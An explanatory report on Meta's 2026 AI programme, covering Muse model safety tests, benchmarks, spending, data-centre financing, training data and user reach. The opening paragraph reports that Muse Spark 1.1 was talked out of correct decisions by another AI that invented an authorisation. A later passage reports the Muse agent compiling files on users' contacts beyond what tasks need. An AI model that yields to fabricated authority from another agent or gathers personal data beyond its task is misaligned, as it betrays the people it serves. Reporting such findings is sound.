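One of Meta's unpublished tests showed that Muse Spark 1.1 can be argued out of a correct decision. Meta wrote scenarios in which two of the model's principles conflicted, and had another AI system argue with it at length. When one principle should clearly have taken priority, the model did the wrong thing in 8.9% of cases. Usually it began with the right answer and defended it several times, then gave way after the other system invented an authorisation. That could be a problem in an agent that reads messages from strangers.

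There is less published evidence on Muse Wonder. Meta called it "our most aligned model to date" but released it with a shorter model card and promised the full safety report later. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises the card, in which Meta could not rule out high risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards but rated all three dangers moderate or lower with them. Meta advised users to have a person confirm anything irreversible.

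Muse Spark Open is harder to safeguard because some of Meta's protections run on its own servers and don't cover downloaded copies. Meta gave the model extra safety training for this reason and said it met the company's thresholds for release. But people with the weights can train the model further, which can weaken or remove its refusals, and Meta published tools for doing this on the day of the release. The earlier Muse Spark 1.1 had already reached Meta's high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, so the risk from the open model depends heavily on how well its extra safety training survives further training. Meta had not yet published its full evaluation when it released the weights.

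### Where Meta stands in December 2026

Meta's competitors soon released stronger models after Muse Wonder came out. On 28 October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index, nine points above Gemini 4 Argon, although only selected users could try it. By 18 November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Since Opus 5.5 had scored 58 and was no longer in the top three, all three leaders presumably scored at least 58, which would put them at least 14 points ahead of Muse Wonder and at least 8 ahead of Wonder Full. After Wonder, Meta released a cheaper model, Ember, but no stronger one.

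The gap depends a lot on the kind of work. These are scores from the autumn, beside a strong competitor on each test:

| Work | Meta | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Legal work from source documents | Wonder Full 13.1% | GPT-6 Astra 8.6% |
| Very long software projects | Wonder Full 57.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 46.3% |
| Rebuilding a whole program from scratch | Wonder Full 59% | Claude Opus 5.5 70.5% |
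| Office tasks across several business programs | Wonder 68% | Gemini 4 Argon 78% |

The first three rows come from Meta's model card, as reported in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026). Meta cautioned that it might not have set up its competitors' models in the best way, and that the result on long software projects was not a controlled comparison. The legal scores are low because a piece of work counts only if it meets every requirement. Meta's model failed to do this about seven times in eight, so a law firm would have to check everything it produced.

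Artificial Analysis' tests support Meta's claim that its models are good with documents. Wonder Full scored 33% on GDP.pdf, a test of professional work with long documents, more than any other model. Ember matched Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra on the office tasks in the table, a strong result for such a cheap model. Meta has lost its early lead in health, since Opus 5.5 beat Wonder Full on a test of professional health questions. Opus 5.5 also beat Wonder Full at operating a desktop computer.

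The rebuild closed most of the gap that Llama 4 left, and all of it for a few kinds of work. When Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder a frontier model that October, its score on the index then in use supported the claim, at least for the Full version. But the version businesses can buy through the API scored two points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, on the current index, and well below the best models from all three labs Zuckerberg set out to match.

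## What does the effort cost, and who pays for it?

Meta expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about twice the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025. Advertisers pay for most of this. But by the third quarter of 2026, the cash from Meta's business no longer covered its spending, and the company was also relying on lenders, outside investors and money it would previously have returned to shareholders.

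Meta does not publish MSL's share of the spending. It reports results for only two segments, its apps and Reality Labs, which makes headsets and glasses. The data centres that train Muse models also rank ads and run Meta AI, so Meta's total spending covers much more than the lab.

### How advertising pays for the computers

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201.0 billion, of which $196.2 billion came from advertising (Meta, 2026). Its apps made an operating profit of $102.5 billion, which more than covered a $19.2 billion loss at Reality Labs. After paying for its data centres and computers, Meta still had $43.6 billion of free cash flow.

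Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running its business and buying buildings and equipment. Meta calculates it as the cash from its operations minus purchases of property and equipment and principal payments on finance leases, which work much like buying in instalments.

The results that Meta (2026) published for April to June 2026 show how little was left a few months later. Revenue was $60.8 billion, and the calculation runs as follows:

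- Profit after tax: $15.85 billion.
- Costs that used no cash that quarter: $14.01 billion, nearly all of it depreciation and shares given to employees.
- Other adjustments, mainly deferred tax: $2.00 billion.
- Cash from operations: 15.85 + 14.01 + 2.00 = $31.86 billion.
- Capital expenditure: $31.08 billion.
- Free cash flow: 31.86 − 31.08 = $0.78 billion, or $784 million before rounding.

Meta could make a large profit and have almost no cash left because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. If Meta pays $5 billion for computers that last five years, its cash falls by $5 billion straight away, but its profit falls by only $1 billion a year. Depreciation that quarter was $6.4 billion, about a fifth of capital expenditure. Most of the cost of the 2026 building programme will therefore reduce profits in later years, whether or not the new AI products are earning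 anything by then.

Free cash flow also leaves out some large payments. Meta spent $4.3 billion that quarter on taxes connected with employees' shares and $1.4 billion on dividends. It borrowed $24.9 billion, which took its long-term debt to $83.7 billion. It still held $90.3 billion in cash and securities, so it was not in trouble. But shareholders had already lost the benefit of share buybacks, on which Meta spent $22.9 billion in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026.

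### The third quarter, with and without the settlement

Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported that Meta's free cash flow turned negative in July to September, at −$2.1 billion. Operating profit also fell, by 37% to $13.0 billion, but mostly because Meta settled with 48 US states in August over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, put the resulting charge at $9.89 billion. Without it, operating profit would have been $22.9 billion, 11% more than a year earlier.

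| | 2025, full year | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $201.0 billion | $60.8 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Cash from operations | $115.8 billion | $31.9 billion | about $32.8 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $72.2 billion | $31.1 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $43.6 billion | $0.8 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The settlement probably had little to do with the negative free cash flow. Meta will pay the states over about ten years, so it had probably paid little of the money by the end of September. Capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion from a year earlier, which more than accounts for the $12.7 billion fall in free cash flow.

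AI also put pressure on profit. Total expenses rose by 68%, or by about 36% without the settlement, while revenue rose by 26%. Susan Li listed rented cloud capacity, depreciation, data centre running costs and payments for other companies' AI among the main causes, according to a Chinese translation of the October call in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026).

The last quarter of 2026 will probably be worse for cash. Meta spent about $86 billion in the first nine months, so it would have to spend another $49 billion by the end of December to reach even the bottom of its range. If cash from operations grows in line with Meta's revenue forecast, it will come to about $45 billion, leaving a shortfall of about $4 billion at the bottom of the range and $14 billion at the top.

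Meta may face another large legal bill. On the day of its October results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal. The full penalty equals about 30% of the cash and securities it held at the end of September.

### Data centres, owned and rented

Companies measure AI data centres by the electrical power they can use, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In July 2025, Zuckerberg announced Meta's first one-gigawatt site, Prometheus in Ohio, which he planned to bring online in 2026. He also announced Hyperion in Louisiana, which he wanted to reach five gigawatts over several years.

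Meta first committed $1.5 billion to a third site, in El Paso, Texas, then raised the figure to more than $10 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026). The site should provide one gigawatt, starting in 2028.

Meta cannot wait until 2028 for all its computers, so it also rents some from suppliers including CoreWeave and Nebius, two "neoclouds", or cloud companies that specialise in AI. The rent is an operating expense, so Meta's capital expenditure understates what it spends on computing.

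### How the El Paso venture works

In July 2026 Meta brought in the investment firm BlackRock to pay for most of the El Paso campus. Funds managed by BlackRock own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. According to Meta, the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $14 billion, which the partners will fund in proportion to their stakes. BlackRock's side is borrowing $12.5 billion to help pay for its share.

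Meta will rent the whole campus. The leases last four years, and Meta can extend them four times, for up to 20 years in total. It has also given the venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up some of the loss if the campus is worth too little later. Suppose Meta left after eight years, when the guaranteed value had fallen to $10 billion, and the campus was worth only $6 billion. Meta could then owe up to $4 billion. (These figures are invented, but the guarantee really does start at about $13 billion and decline over time.)

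Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* that the arrangement keeps most of the cost off Meta's books, and the terms largely support this. Had Meta built the campus alone, it would have recorded about $14 billion of capital expenditure. Its 20% share is $2.8 billion, and a company that BlackRock controls owes the debt. US tenants must record a liability for future rent, but generally only for the period they are reasonably certain to stay. A four-year lease with options can therefore add much less to Meta's balance sheet than a fixed 20-year lease.

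Meta still carries much of the risk. Its guarantee starts slightly above the amount of the debt, so lenders are relying heavily on Meta's promise even though Meta is not the borrower. The venture also lowers Meta's capital expenditure now, but Meta will pay rent later, and BlackRock's investors will expect a return. In exchange, Meta mainly gets flexibility, because it can leave after four years if it needs fewer data centres than expected.

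Meta made a similar arrangement for Hyperion in October 2025. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) reported the same 80/20 split, with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital holding the larger share, and development costs of about $27 billion. Together the two projects cost about $41 billion, of which Meta's partners fund about $33 billion. Neither figure appears to include the AI computers that will fill the buildings, and Meta presumably has to pay for those on its own.

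### How Meta's position differs from other labs'

OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors for much of their growth and have to keep persuading outsiders to provide more money. They rent computing from large cloud companies, some of which also own stakes in them. Meta can keep spending for as long as people buy its advertising, and other shareholders have little power to stop it because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

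The disadvantage is that Meta has more to lose if it builds too much. A lab that rents its computers can give them back when the contract ends, whereas Meta owns them or, as in El Paso, guarantees part of the building's value. Advertising pays for much of Google's AI too, but Google has a large cloud business that can sell its spare computing capacity. Meta is only starting to look for such customers.

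### Why outside revenue became attractive

Meta's free cash flow is around zero, so it has to fund any further expansion through borrowing, partners or savings. A product that earns enough to pay for its own computers is therefore worth more to Meta than it was in 2025.

Renting out computing power is the quickest way to earn such revenue. On 1 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its excess computing power, in competition with Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*). Meta's shares rose by more than 10%, after falling by almost 15% earlier in the year. CoreWeave's shares fell by 10.8% and Nebius's by 12.4% because investors feared that the two companies would lose Meta as a customer and have to compete with it (The News International, 2026, *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing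 power*).

"Excess" doesn't describe this computing power well. On the July call, Li said Meta was short of capacity even for its core business, where it still had profitable uses for more. When Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked why a company would consider selling computing while buying it from others, Zuckerberg answered that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". If Meta rented out computers, it could therefore probably use fewer of them itself. Li presented the option as a way to help pay for construction while keeping the computers available for when Meta needed them.

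Zuckerberg still preferred to sell access to models because of the higher margins. In October he gave another reason, saying that training is a large fixed cost, so Meta should use each trained model for as much profitable work as it can. The new business unit is meant to find that work.

The Muse agent creates the opposite problem, because each additional user adds to the cost. Zuckerberg told investors in October that the agent used an enormous amount of computing. Meta had launched it only in the United States and Canada and, according to Eastmoney, was holding back a global launch because of the cost. Zuckerberg expected the agent to become more than ten times as efficient within a year. It could then turn a profit once revenue had grown, and become highly profitable within several years if efficiency kept improving quickly.

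Suppose, for illustration, that the agent costs $300 a year to run for each user. A billion users would cost $300 billion a year, more than Meta's entire revenue. If the cost per user fell tenfold, the total would be $30 billion, which Meta could afford if each user brought in even a modest amount.

Zuckerberg expects the agent to eventually earn more per user than Meta's apps do, as Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. The apps already earn hundreds of dollars a year from each American user. The efficiency target seems more believable than this revenue forecast, since AI has often become cheaper to run very quickly. But users may give the agent longer and harder tasks as it improves, which would cancel out some of the saving.

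### What investors object to, and how Meta answers

Investors have complained about the spending throughout the lab's growth. In October 2025 Meta reported strong results, but its shares fell because it warned that expenses would rise much faster in 2026, according to KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). A year later Melissa Otto, who heads research at Visible Alpha, wrote in a note reported by Gerut that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders.

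In July, Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked Zuckerberg whether Meta needed to develop its own models if good open-weight ones were becoming common. Zuckerberg replied that the open models were weaker than the best closed ones and, as he had argued for Llama, that relying on other companies' models was risky. He also thought Meta could build better products if it controlled the model as well as the data centres and software. He acknowledged that the investment was "a big bet".

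Li answered by explaining how Meta would limit the damage if the bet went wrong. Meta was trying to get as much capacity as possible for 2026 and 2027, which it was confident it would use. For 2028 onwards, it was securing land, power and buildings but leaving decisions about chips until later. This is sensible, because buildings last much longer than AI chips and Meta can fill them gradually. But it doesn't reduce the risk on the computers Meta is buying in 2026, which account for much of the current strain.

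Meta has also looked for money elsewhere. It expects to cut Reality Labs' annual loss to about $15 billion in 2027. In January 2027 it will introduce a new class of non-voting shares. It could sell these to raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control, but it has announced no plan to do so.

The best evidence for Meta's side is that advertising revenue was $12.8 billion higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Better recommendations and ad ranking probably explain some of that increase, so part of the investment is already paying off. But the advertising business needs frontier models least, so the return on training them depends mostly on the agent and on sales to businesses. According to Eastmoney's summary of the October call, these may begin to add revenue in 2027 but will take longer to do so on a large scale.

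## What is Meta's social-media data worth to its AI models?

Meta's data is worth a lot to the advertising business that pays for its computers, and probably much less to its Muse models. Public posts, photos and videos help with training, but Meta does not seem to have published a measurement of how much. This material also contains few examples of the coding and office work that companies want AI to do. Meta's knowledge of individual users might be worth more in a personal assistant, although competitors can get much of the same information by asking their own users.

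Meta can use data in four ways. The first two are pretraining and post-training, the two stages of training a model. Meta can also personalise an answer by giving the finished model facts about the user along with the question, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Finally, it can feed the data to the separate systems that rank posts and ads.

| Data | Does Meta train Muse on it? | Other main uses |
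|---|---|---|
| Public posts, photos and videos | Yes | Recommendations |
| Private messages | No, unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta's AI | Few |
| Records of what people watch, like and click | Unclear | Ranking posts and ads |
| Conversations with Meta AI | Yes | Personalising answers and, in most regions, posts and ads |
| Businesses' catalogues and sales results | Unclear | Ranking ads, shopping tools |

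Much of what is known about Muse's training comes from a form that EU law requires. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, Meta said it had trained the model on conversations with its AI and on data from its other services. It reported more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, for images and video, and for audio. That is the highest range on the form, so the real totals could be far larger.

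Meta did not say what share of the training data came from its own apps. It described that data only as coming from services "like Facebook and Instagram", which could mean anything from captions to clicks. AIAL, an Irish research group, grades these forms, and its assessment *Muse Spark* (2026) gave Meta a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Meta's highest transparency score was for user data, but the form's questions on that topic are mostly yes-or-no.

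### Public posts, photos and videos

Meta makes a modest claim for its users' posts. On its page about training data, it credits public and licensed data with the "breadth and quality needed for general intelligence". It lists public content from its own apps separately, and says this helps the models to be "contextually aware" and to behave as people expect. Meta probably doesn't think Facebook posts make its models more intelligent, since it doesn't say so there.

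Social-media posts might not add much in pretraining, because a network that predicts the next token learns most from text in which good prediction requires following an argument. Predicting the last line of a proof or the end of a long program is easier with an understanding of what came before. A caption that reads "best day ever" under a picture of a beach teaches much less. Posts do show how people talk, including slang and languages that have few books online, which should help an assistant sound natural.

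Meta probably has enough public posts to train on. If people wrote a billion a day, averaging 30 tokens each (both numbers are invented), they would produce about 11 trillion tokens a year. But many posts repeat each other or contain little information, and Meta removes duplicates and low-quality content before training.

Competitors can also get some of this text. heise's *Meta is allowed to use your public data* pointed out that anyone can see public posts, and that OpenAI may use them too. But Meta's terms forbid automated copying and many posts are hard to read without logging in, so Meta has a much fuller collection than anyone else. Other companies also have their own collections. Microsoft's LinkedIn, for example, trains AI on its members' profiles and public posts, according to Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*.

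Photos and videos are probably worth more than the text. They often come with captions, and videos show how things move and sound. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image, its picture generator, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of images and video, again including data from Facebook and Instagram. If LeCun is right that machines have to learn about the physical world mainly from video, Meta's videos could become much more valuable, though Google would benefit at least as much from YouTube.

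Meta could test what the posts add fairly simply, by training two small models with the same amount of computation, leaving its own apps' data out of one, and comparing the results. It already trains series of small models to test its methods, so it may well have done this privately.

### What European law allows

In Europe, Meta had to delay training on public posts by about a year. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Meta relied on "legitimate interest" rather than consent, which lets a company use data without asking first if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned.

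Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, about the plan in March 2024. The commission raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. That December, the EU's data protection authorities issued an opinion on how to assess AI training, and Meta presented a revised plan.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (21 May 2025) lists the changes Meta had made. Meta had given users more notice and an easier objection form, and had added measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the models' output. The plan covered only adults' public posts, so people could also keep their posts out by making them private. The commission neither formally approved the training nor stopped it, but asked Meta to report that October on how well the safeguards worked.

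A consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start. According to heise's *Urgent decision*, it reasoned roughly as follows:

- Training AI is a legitimate purpose.
- Meta had no equally effective way to do it that intruded less on users, because training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full.
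- Meta's interest outweighed that of its users, who had known about the plan since 2024 and could object.

The court also considered the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. On a preliminary assessment, it found no unlawful combination of data. The ruling came in urgent proceedings and could not be appealed, but the association could still bring a full case.

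The court went further on sensitive data in its published reasons. The GDPR generally bans the use of information about matters like health, religion and sexuality, except for what people have "manifestly made public" themselves. As heise's *Cologne ruling* explains, the court thought a public post met that test. This makes sense when someone posts about their own illness, but much less when they post about a friend's, since the friend made nothing public.

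Old posts are also a problem. Meta said it would use all public information on adults' profiles, however old, but someone who posted a photo in 2012 had no reason to expect that it would be used to train a language model. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, told the Cologne court that he considered it legally possible to train on posts from after mid-2024. Meta had told users about its plans by then.

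The right to object protects people only from later training. The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner (2025) warned that current technology cannot remove the influence of data already used to train a model. Meta can also use the posts of everyone who does nothing, and it would almost certainly have got far fewer if it had needed consent.

Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out of having their data used for AI training. Users elsewhere could delete their posts or their conversations with Meta AI, and Meta said it would leave deleted material out of future training.

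The delay does not seem to have harmed Meta much. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, before the European training began, and nobody has suggested that more European posts would have prevented its poor reception.

### Private messages

Messages between friends contain much of what an assistant would find useful, such as plans, tastes and arguments. Meta cannot read most WhatsApp messages, because the sender's phone encrypts each one and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it.

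Meta also has a policy against training AI on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI (*Privacy Matters*, 2023). The person who shares a message need not have written it. If Anna pastes Ben's message into Meta AI and asks how to reply, Meta receives Ben's words without having asked him. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) notes that Facebook's revised privacy policy expressly covers information that other people give its AI about a user.

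Meta treats messages to businesses differently. It said in *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe* that it might in future use what people share with a business to improve its AI. As more businesses use AI agents to answer customers on WhatsApp, these conversations could become a useful record of sales and complaints. They might also contain things that neither the businesses nor their customers want Meta to learn from.

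In the second quarter of 2026, Meta introduced an incognito mode for its assistant in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that "even Meta can't see" these conversations and that strong privacy would be a fundamental part of Meta's agents, according to Meta's transcript of the July call. If Meta can't see the incognito conversations, it can't train on them or use them to choose ads. People are likely to use incognito mode for their most personal questions, so Meta would lose access to the conversations it could learn the most from.

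### What people watch, and what they buy

When someone watches a video, Meta can record which account watched it, for how long, and whether the person liked or shared it. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* explains that the system predicts what will interest people next based on who and what they have recently followed, liked or engaged with.

These records are excellent for training a recommendation system because nobody has to label them. When the system predicts that a person will watch a video to the end, Meta knows seconds later whether the prediction was right. More history can also help. Meta's largest single improvement to Reels rankings combined a faster system with a new design that uses more of each user's history, and it raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Instagram has 2 billion daily users, so even a small percentage increase adds many sessions.

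The same records are a poor way to teach reasoning. They show that a person stopped watching after eleven seconds but not why, and they contain no reasoning steps for a model to imitate. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, and a like doesn't show that anything is correct. Zuckerberg gave a similar reason why coding agents took off first, calling coding "an inherently digital and closed loop activity". A model can run a program's tests and try again if they fail. The version of Maverick that Meta tuned for human voters also showed that a model can be good at winning approval without being especially capable.

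Meta may not train Muse on viewing records. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reproduces the clause on AI development from Meta's privacy policy. The clause covers public content, conversations with Meta's AI, and information from partners, vendors and third parties. It doesn't list what people watch or click, though the wording on Meta's EU form is broad enough to include it.

Businesses also upload their product catalogues to Meta, and many report their sales so that Meta can tell which ads worked. The sales data is probably the most valuable data Meta has, because Meta can use it to predict purchases as well as clicks. A new AI lab could not easily collect anything similar, since it would first need millions of advertisers.

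Product catalogues are more useful for looking things up than for training. Prices and stock change daily, so a model that learned them months ago would get them wrong. When someone asks for a present under $50, a shopping assistant should search the current catalogue and have the model compare the results. In January 2026 Zuckerberg promised shopping tools that would find products from the businesses in Meta's catalogue, according to TechCrunch's *Zuckerberg teases agentic commerce tools and major AI rollout in 2026*. Such tools would give Meta an advantage in shopping, but they would work about as well with another company's language model.

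### Conversations with Meta AI

People's conversations with Meta AI are more useful for training a language model than social-media posts are. They show what people ask for in their own words, and often whether the answer was good. If a user rephrases the same question three times, the assistant has probably failed. Meta can collect such failures, have people or a stronger model write better answers, train on those answers, and check whether the next version does better.

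When Meta announced plans in April 2025 to train its AI on European users' data, it said it would also use people's questions to Meta AI (Fortune, 2025). It was already doing so outside Europe, and Axios noted that this included photos taken with Meta's Ray-Ban glasses when they were part of a question.

More than a billion people use Meta AI each month, so Meta has plenty of conversations to learn from. But OpenAI and Google also learn from enormous numbers of conversations, and theirs may be more useful for business products. Someone with a spreadsheet problem is probably more likely to ask ChatGPT than the assistant in WhatsApp, so Meta sees fewer examples of the work it most needs to learn.

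Since 16 December 2025, Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI to choose which posts and ads they see. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots. This could be very valuable for advertising, because someone who asks which boots suit wide feet is much closer to buying a pair than someone who liked a photo of a mountain. Meta has not published how much revenue the change added.

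The policy has several limits:

- **Region.** Meta left out the EU, the UK and South Korea, "at least initially", according to Fortune (2025).
- **Date.** Meta excluded conversations from before 16 December 2025.
- **Topic.** Meta says it doesn't use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, race or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads.
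- **Account.** Conversations on WhatsApp affect what people see on Facebook or Instagram only if they have linked the accounts in Meta's Accounts Center.

Users elsewhere cannot opt out, although they can adjust which ads and posts they see. Meta promises not to use conversations about certain topics, such as illness, for ads, but that promise does not cover training or choosing ordinary posts.

Meta's two uses of these conversations could conflict. An assistant gets better as people tell it more, but they may hold back once a question about debt could affect their feed.

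### Planning a birthday

Zuckerberg has argued that Meta's knowledge of its users will make its AI better. On a call with investors in January 2026, he spoke of "AI that understands our personal context", meaning people's history, interests, content and relationships (Fortune, 2026). He added that much of an agent's value comes from the context it can access, and that Meta could provide a uniquely personal experience.

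Suppose Leila asks an assistant to plan a birthday dinner for her brother Sam. An assistant with no information about either of them can suggest a budget, a timetable and some kinds of restaurant, though a good one would first ask her a few questions. An assistant with access to Meta's data could start by drafting a plan.

| What the plan needs | Where Meta might find it | How another assistant could get it |
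|---|---|---|
| Sam's birthday | His Facebook profile | Leila's calendar |
| Whom to invite | Friends they share, people tagged in photos | Leila's contacts, or a question |
| What Sam eats | Something Leila told Meta AI last year | A question |
| A present | Sam's posts about climbing | A question |
| When Leila is free | Her calendar, if she connects it | Her calendar, if she connects it |

With this information, the assistant could propose dinner for eight on the Saturday, find a vegetarian restaurant near Sam's home, suggest a climbing rope, and draft the invitations. Leila would mainly have to correct its suggestions. She might have to correct quite a lot, because social media shows what people once liked but often misses what has changed since. Sam may have given up climbing in 2022, for example, and fallen out with one of the friends in the photos.

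The context saves Leila perhaps five minutes of typing. It doesn't help the assistant compare menus, notice that the restaurant closes early or recover when a booking fails, all of which depend on the model. So a competitor with a better model can make up for most of the missing context by asking Leila four questions. Meta's context matters more for small requests that people wouldn't bother to explain, and for an agent that acts without being asked, such as one that reminds her of the upcoming birthday.

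Other companies also have personal data. In November 2025 Google announced that Gemini Deep Research, its research assistant, could use information from people's Gmail, Drive and Chat, according to Open Terms Archive. Email tends to contain bookings, receipts and appointments, which are more useful for completing tasks than old likes, though Meta probably has better data on which relationships matter to people.

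An assistant also learns about a person through use. Meta's launch post for Muse Wonder describes "Active Memory", the model's ability to carry details about a person between conversations and retrieve them when relevant. This requires no Facebook history, and any competitor whose assistant has a memory can gain the same kind of knowledge.

The Muse agent already gathers a lot of context. It needs personal details to do tasks such as ordering groceries or phoning customer service, which ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) describes. Booth's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which examined the agent's internal instructions for TIME, found that it maps its users' contacts, including people who don't use it, and shares anonymised insights across Meta's system. For example, it could have a file on a contact named Sam even if he had never opened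 the app. Some of this is hard to avoid, since planning a dinner for Sam requires information about him, but a continuously updated file is much more than that task needs.

Meta's launch post for Muse Wonder reports leading results on tests of memory, but these don't show whether Facebook or Instagram data makes the assistant better. Meta could find out by letting the assistant use that data for a random half of users, then counting how often each group finished a task or had to correct the assistant. Meta routinely runs such experiments on ads but has published no results for the assistant, which is a reason to treat the claimed advantage as a plausible guess.

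### Where Meta gets examples of work

Agents need to learn the sequences of steps that make up office work, and social media contains very few of them. Plenty of finished code is public, and every lab has trained on it, but there are far fewer examples of how an engineer tracks down a fault or an accountant finds out why two totals disagree.

Meta buys some of this material. Scale agreed to sell it more data in 2025, and on the EU form for Muse Spark, Meta reported using outside vendor networks, commercially licensed data and other private datasets. It also trained the model on synthetic data, examples that other AI models had written, including ideal responses. This data helps, but it gives Meta no particular advantage, because competitors can pay similar suppliers and generate synthetic data with better models.

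In April 2026 Meta turned to its own staff for AI training data that competitors could not buy. It began installing software on US employees' computers to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune that the software also took some screenshots. Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative and promised not to use the data in performance reviews.

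The recordings were meant to help Meta's models use software. In an internal announcement, Meta said the models were good at research and coding but still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. If an employee filed an expense claim, for example, the recording would show the form on the screen, a click on the currency menu, the choice of euros, and then the next field. A developer can train a model to predict each action from the screen and the goal.

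Zuckerberg told staff that models learn from watching really smart people do things, and that Meta's employees were much more intelligent on average than the workers it could otherwise find, according to a Chinese summary of the Guardian's report, Bianews' *Meta暂停监控训练员工键盘鼠标行为* (2026). He expected the data on his engineers' work to improve the models' coding considerably. He may have been right, since labelling firms would struggle to hire thousands of experienced engineers for ordinary days of work. But data from one technology company would teach a model little about how a hospital or an insurer operates.

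Many employees objected. Meta at first gave them no way to opt out, and they worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, or help build systems that would replace them. By early June, more than 1,500 had signed a petition against it. Toohey (2026) reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

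Later that month, an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the recordings, which included private conversations. Washenko (2026) reported on 22 June, in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, that Meta had suspended the programme while it investigated. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

The programme was still suspended in September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the recordings. Meta has indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned, so it would have to persuade its engineers to volunteer. Those who fear the models will replace them have good reason to refuse.

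## What does a base of 3.6 billion daily users do for an AI product?

Meta can put a new AI product in front of more people than almost any other company. Veiga reported that an average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day in the third quarter of 2026. Through this reach, Meta has got a very large number of people to try its AI products once, but whether they come back seems to depend mostly on how good the product is.

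Meta counts people who log in to at least one of its apps on a given day, so someone who opens three counts once. The total fell by 20 million in early 2026, the first quarterly drop since Meta began publishing it in 2019, according to Sherwood News. Zuckerberg blamed internet outages in Iran and blocks in Russia, and the number has since recovered.

### From seeing a product to paying for it

Meta can skip most of the work a new AI company has to do to get people to find its product, install it and create an account. It put Meta AI inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, so people can start a conversation in an app they already have open, with their existing account. Fortune reported that in January 2025 Zuckerberg told investors not to expect money from Meta AI right away, because Meta first makes a product good and then scales it up.

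Seeing a product is only the first stage. A person may then try it, use it regularly, and eventually pay for it or buy something through it. The number of regular users is roughly:

regular users = people who see it × share who try it × share who keep using it

Meta's apps greatly increase the number of people who see an AI product and make it easier to try. The share who keep using it depends mainly on the product itself. The number of regular users equals the number of people who see the product, multiplied by the share who try it and the share of those who stay, so a company with more reach gains more users from the same product improvement. If 200 million people see an assistant and 5% try it, raising the share who stay from 10% to 30% adds 2 million regular users. A start-up that reaches 2 million people, with the same 5% trying its assistant, would gain only 20,000.

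Meta gives up revenue when it promotes its own product in ad space it could sell. If a thousand showings of an ad would have sold for $10, and they bring in two new users, each user costs Meta $5 in lost revenue. A competitor would pay about the same for that ad. Meta saves money mainly through placements it doesn't sell to anyone, such as the Meta AI button in WhatsApp.

Meta can also use its reach to keep a weak product going until it improves. Threads, its competitor to X, lost most of its early daily users within weeks of its launch in July 2023. Meta kept showing Threads posts in Instagram and Facebook, and by July 2026 the app had more than 500 million monthly users.

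Regular use also produces feedback that Meta can learn from. Zuckerberg described this as a "flywheel" on the July 2026 call, because a better product gets more use. But this depends on people actually using the product, since Meta learns very little from someone who opens an assistant by accident and closes it again.

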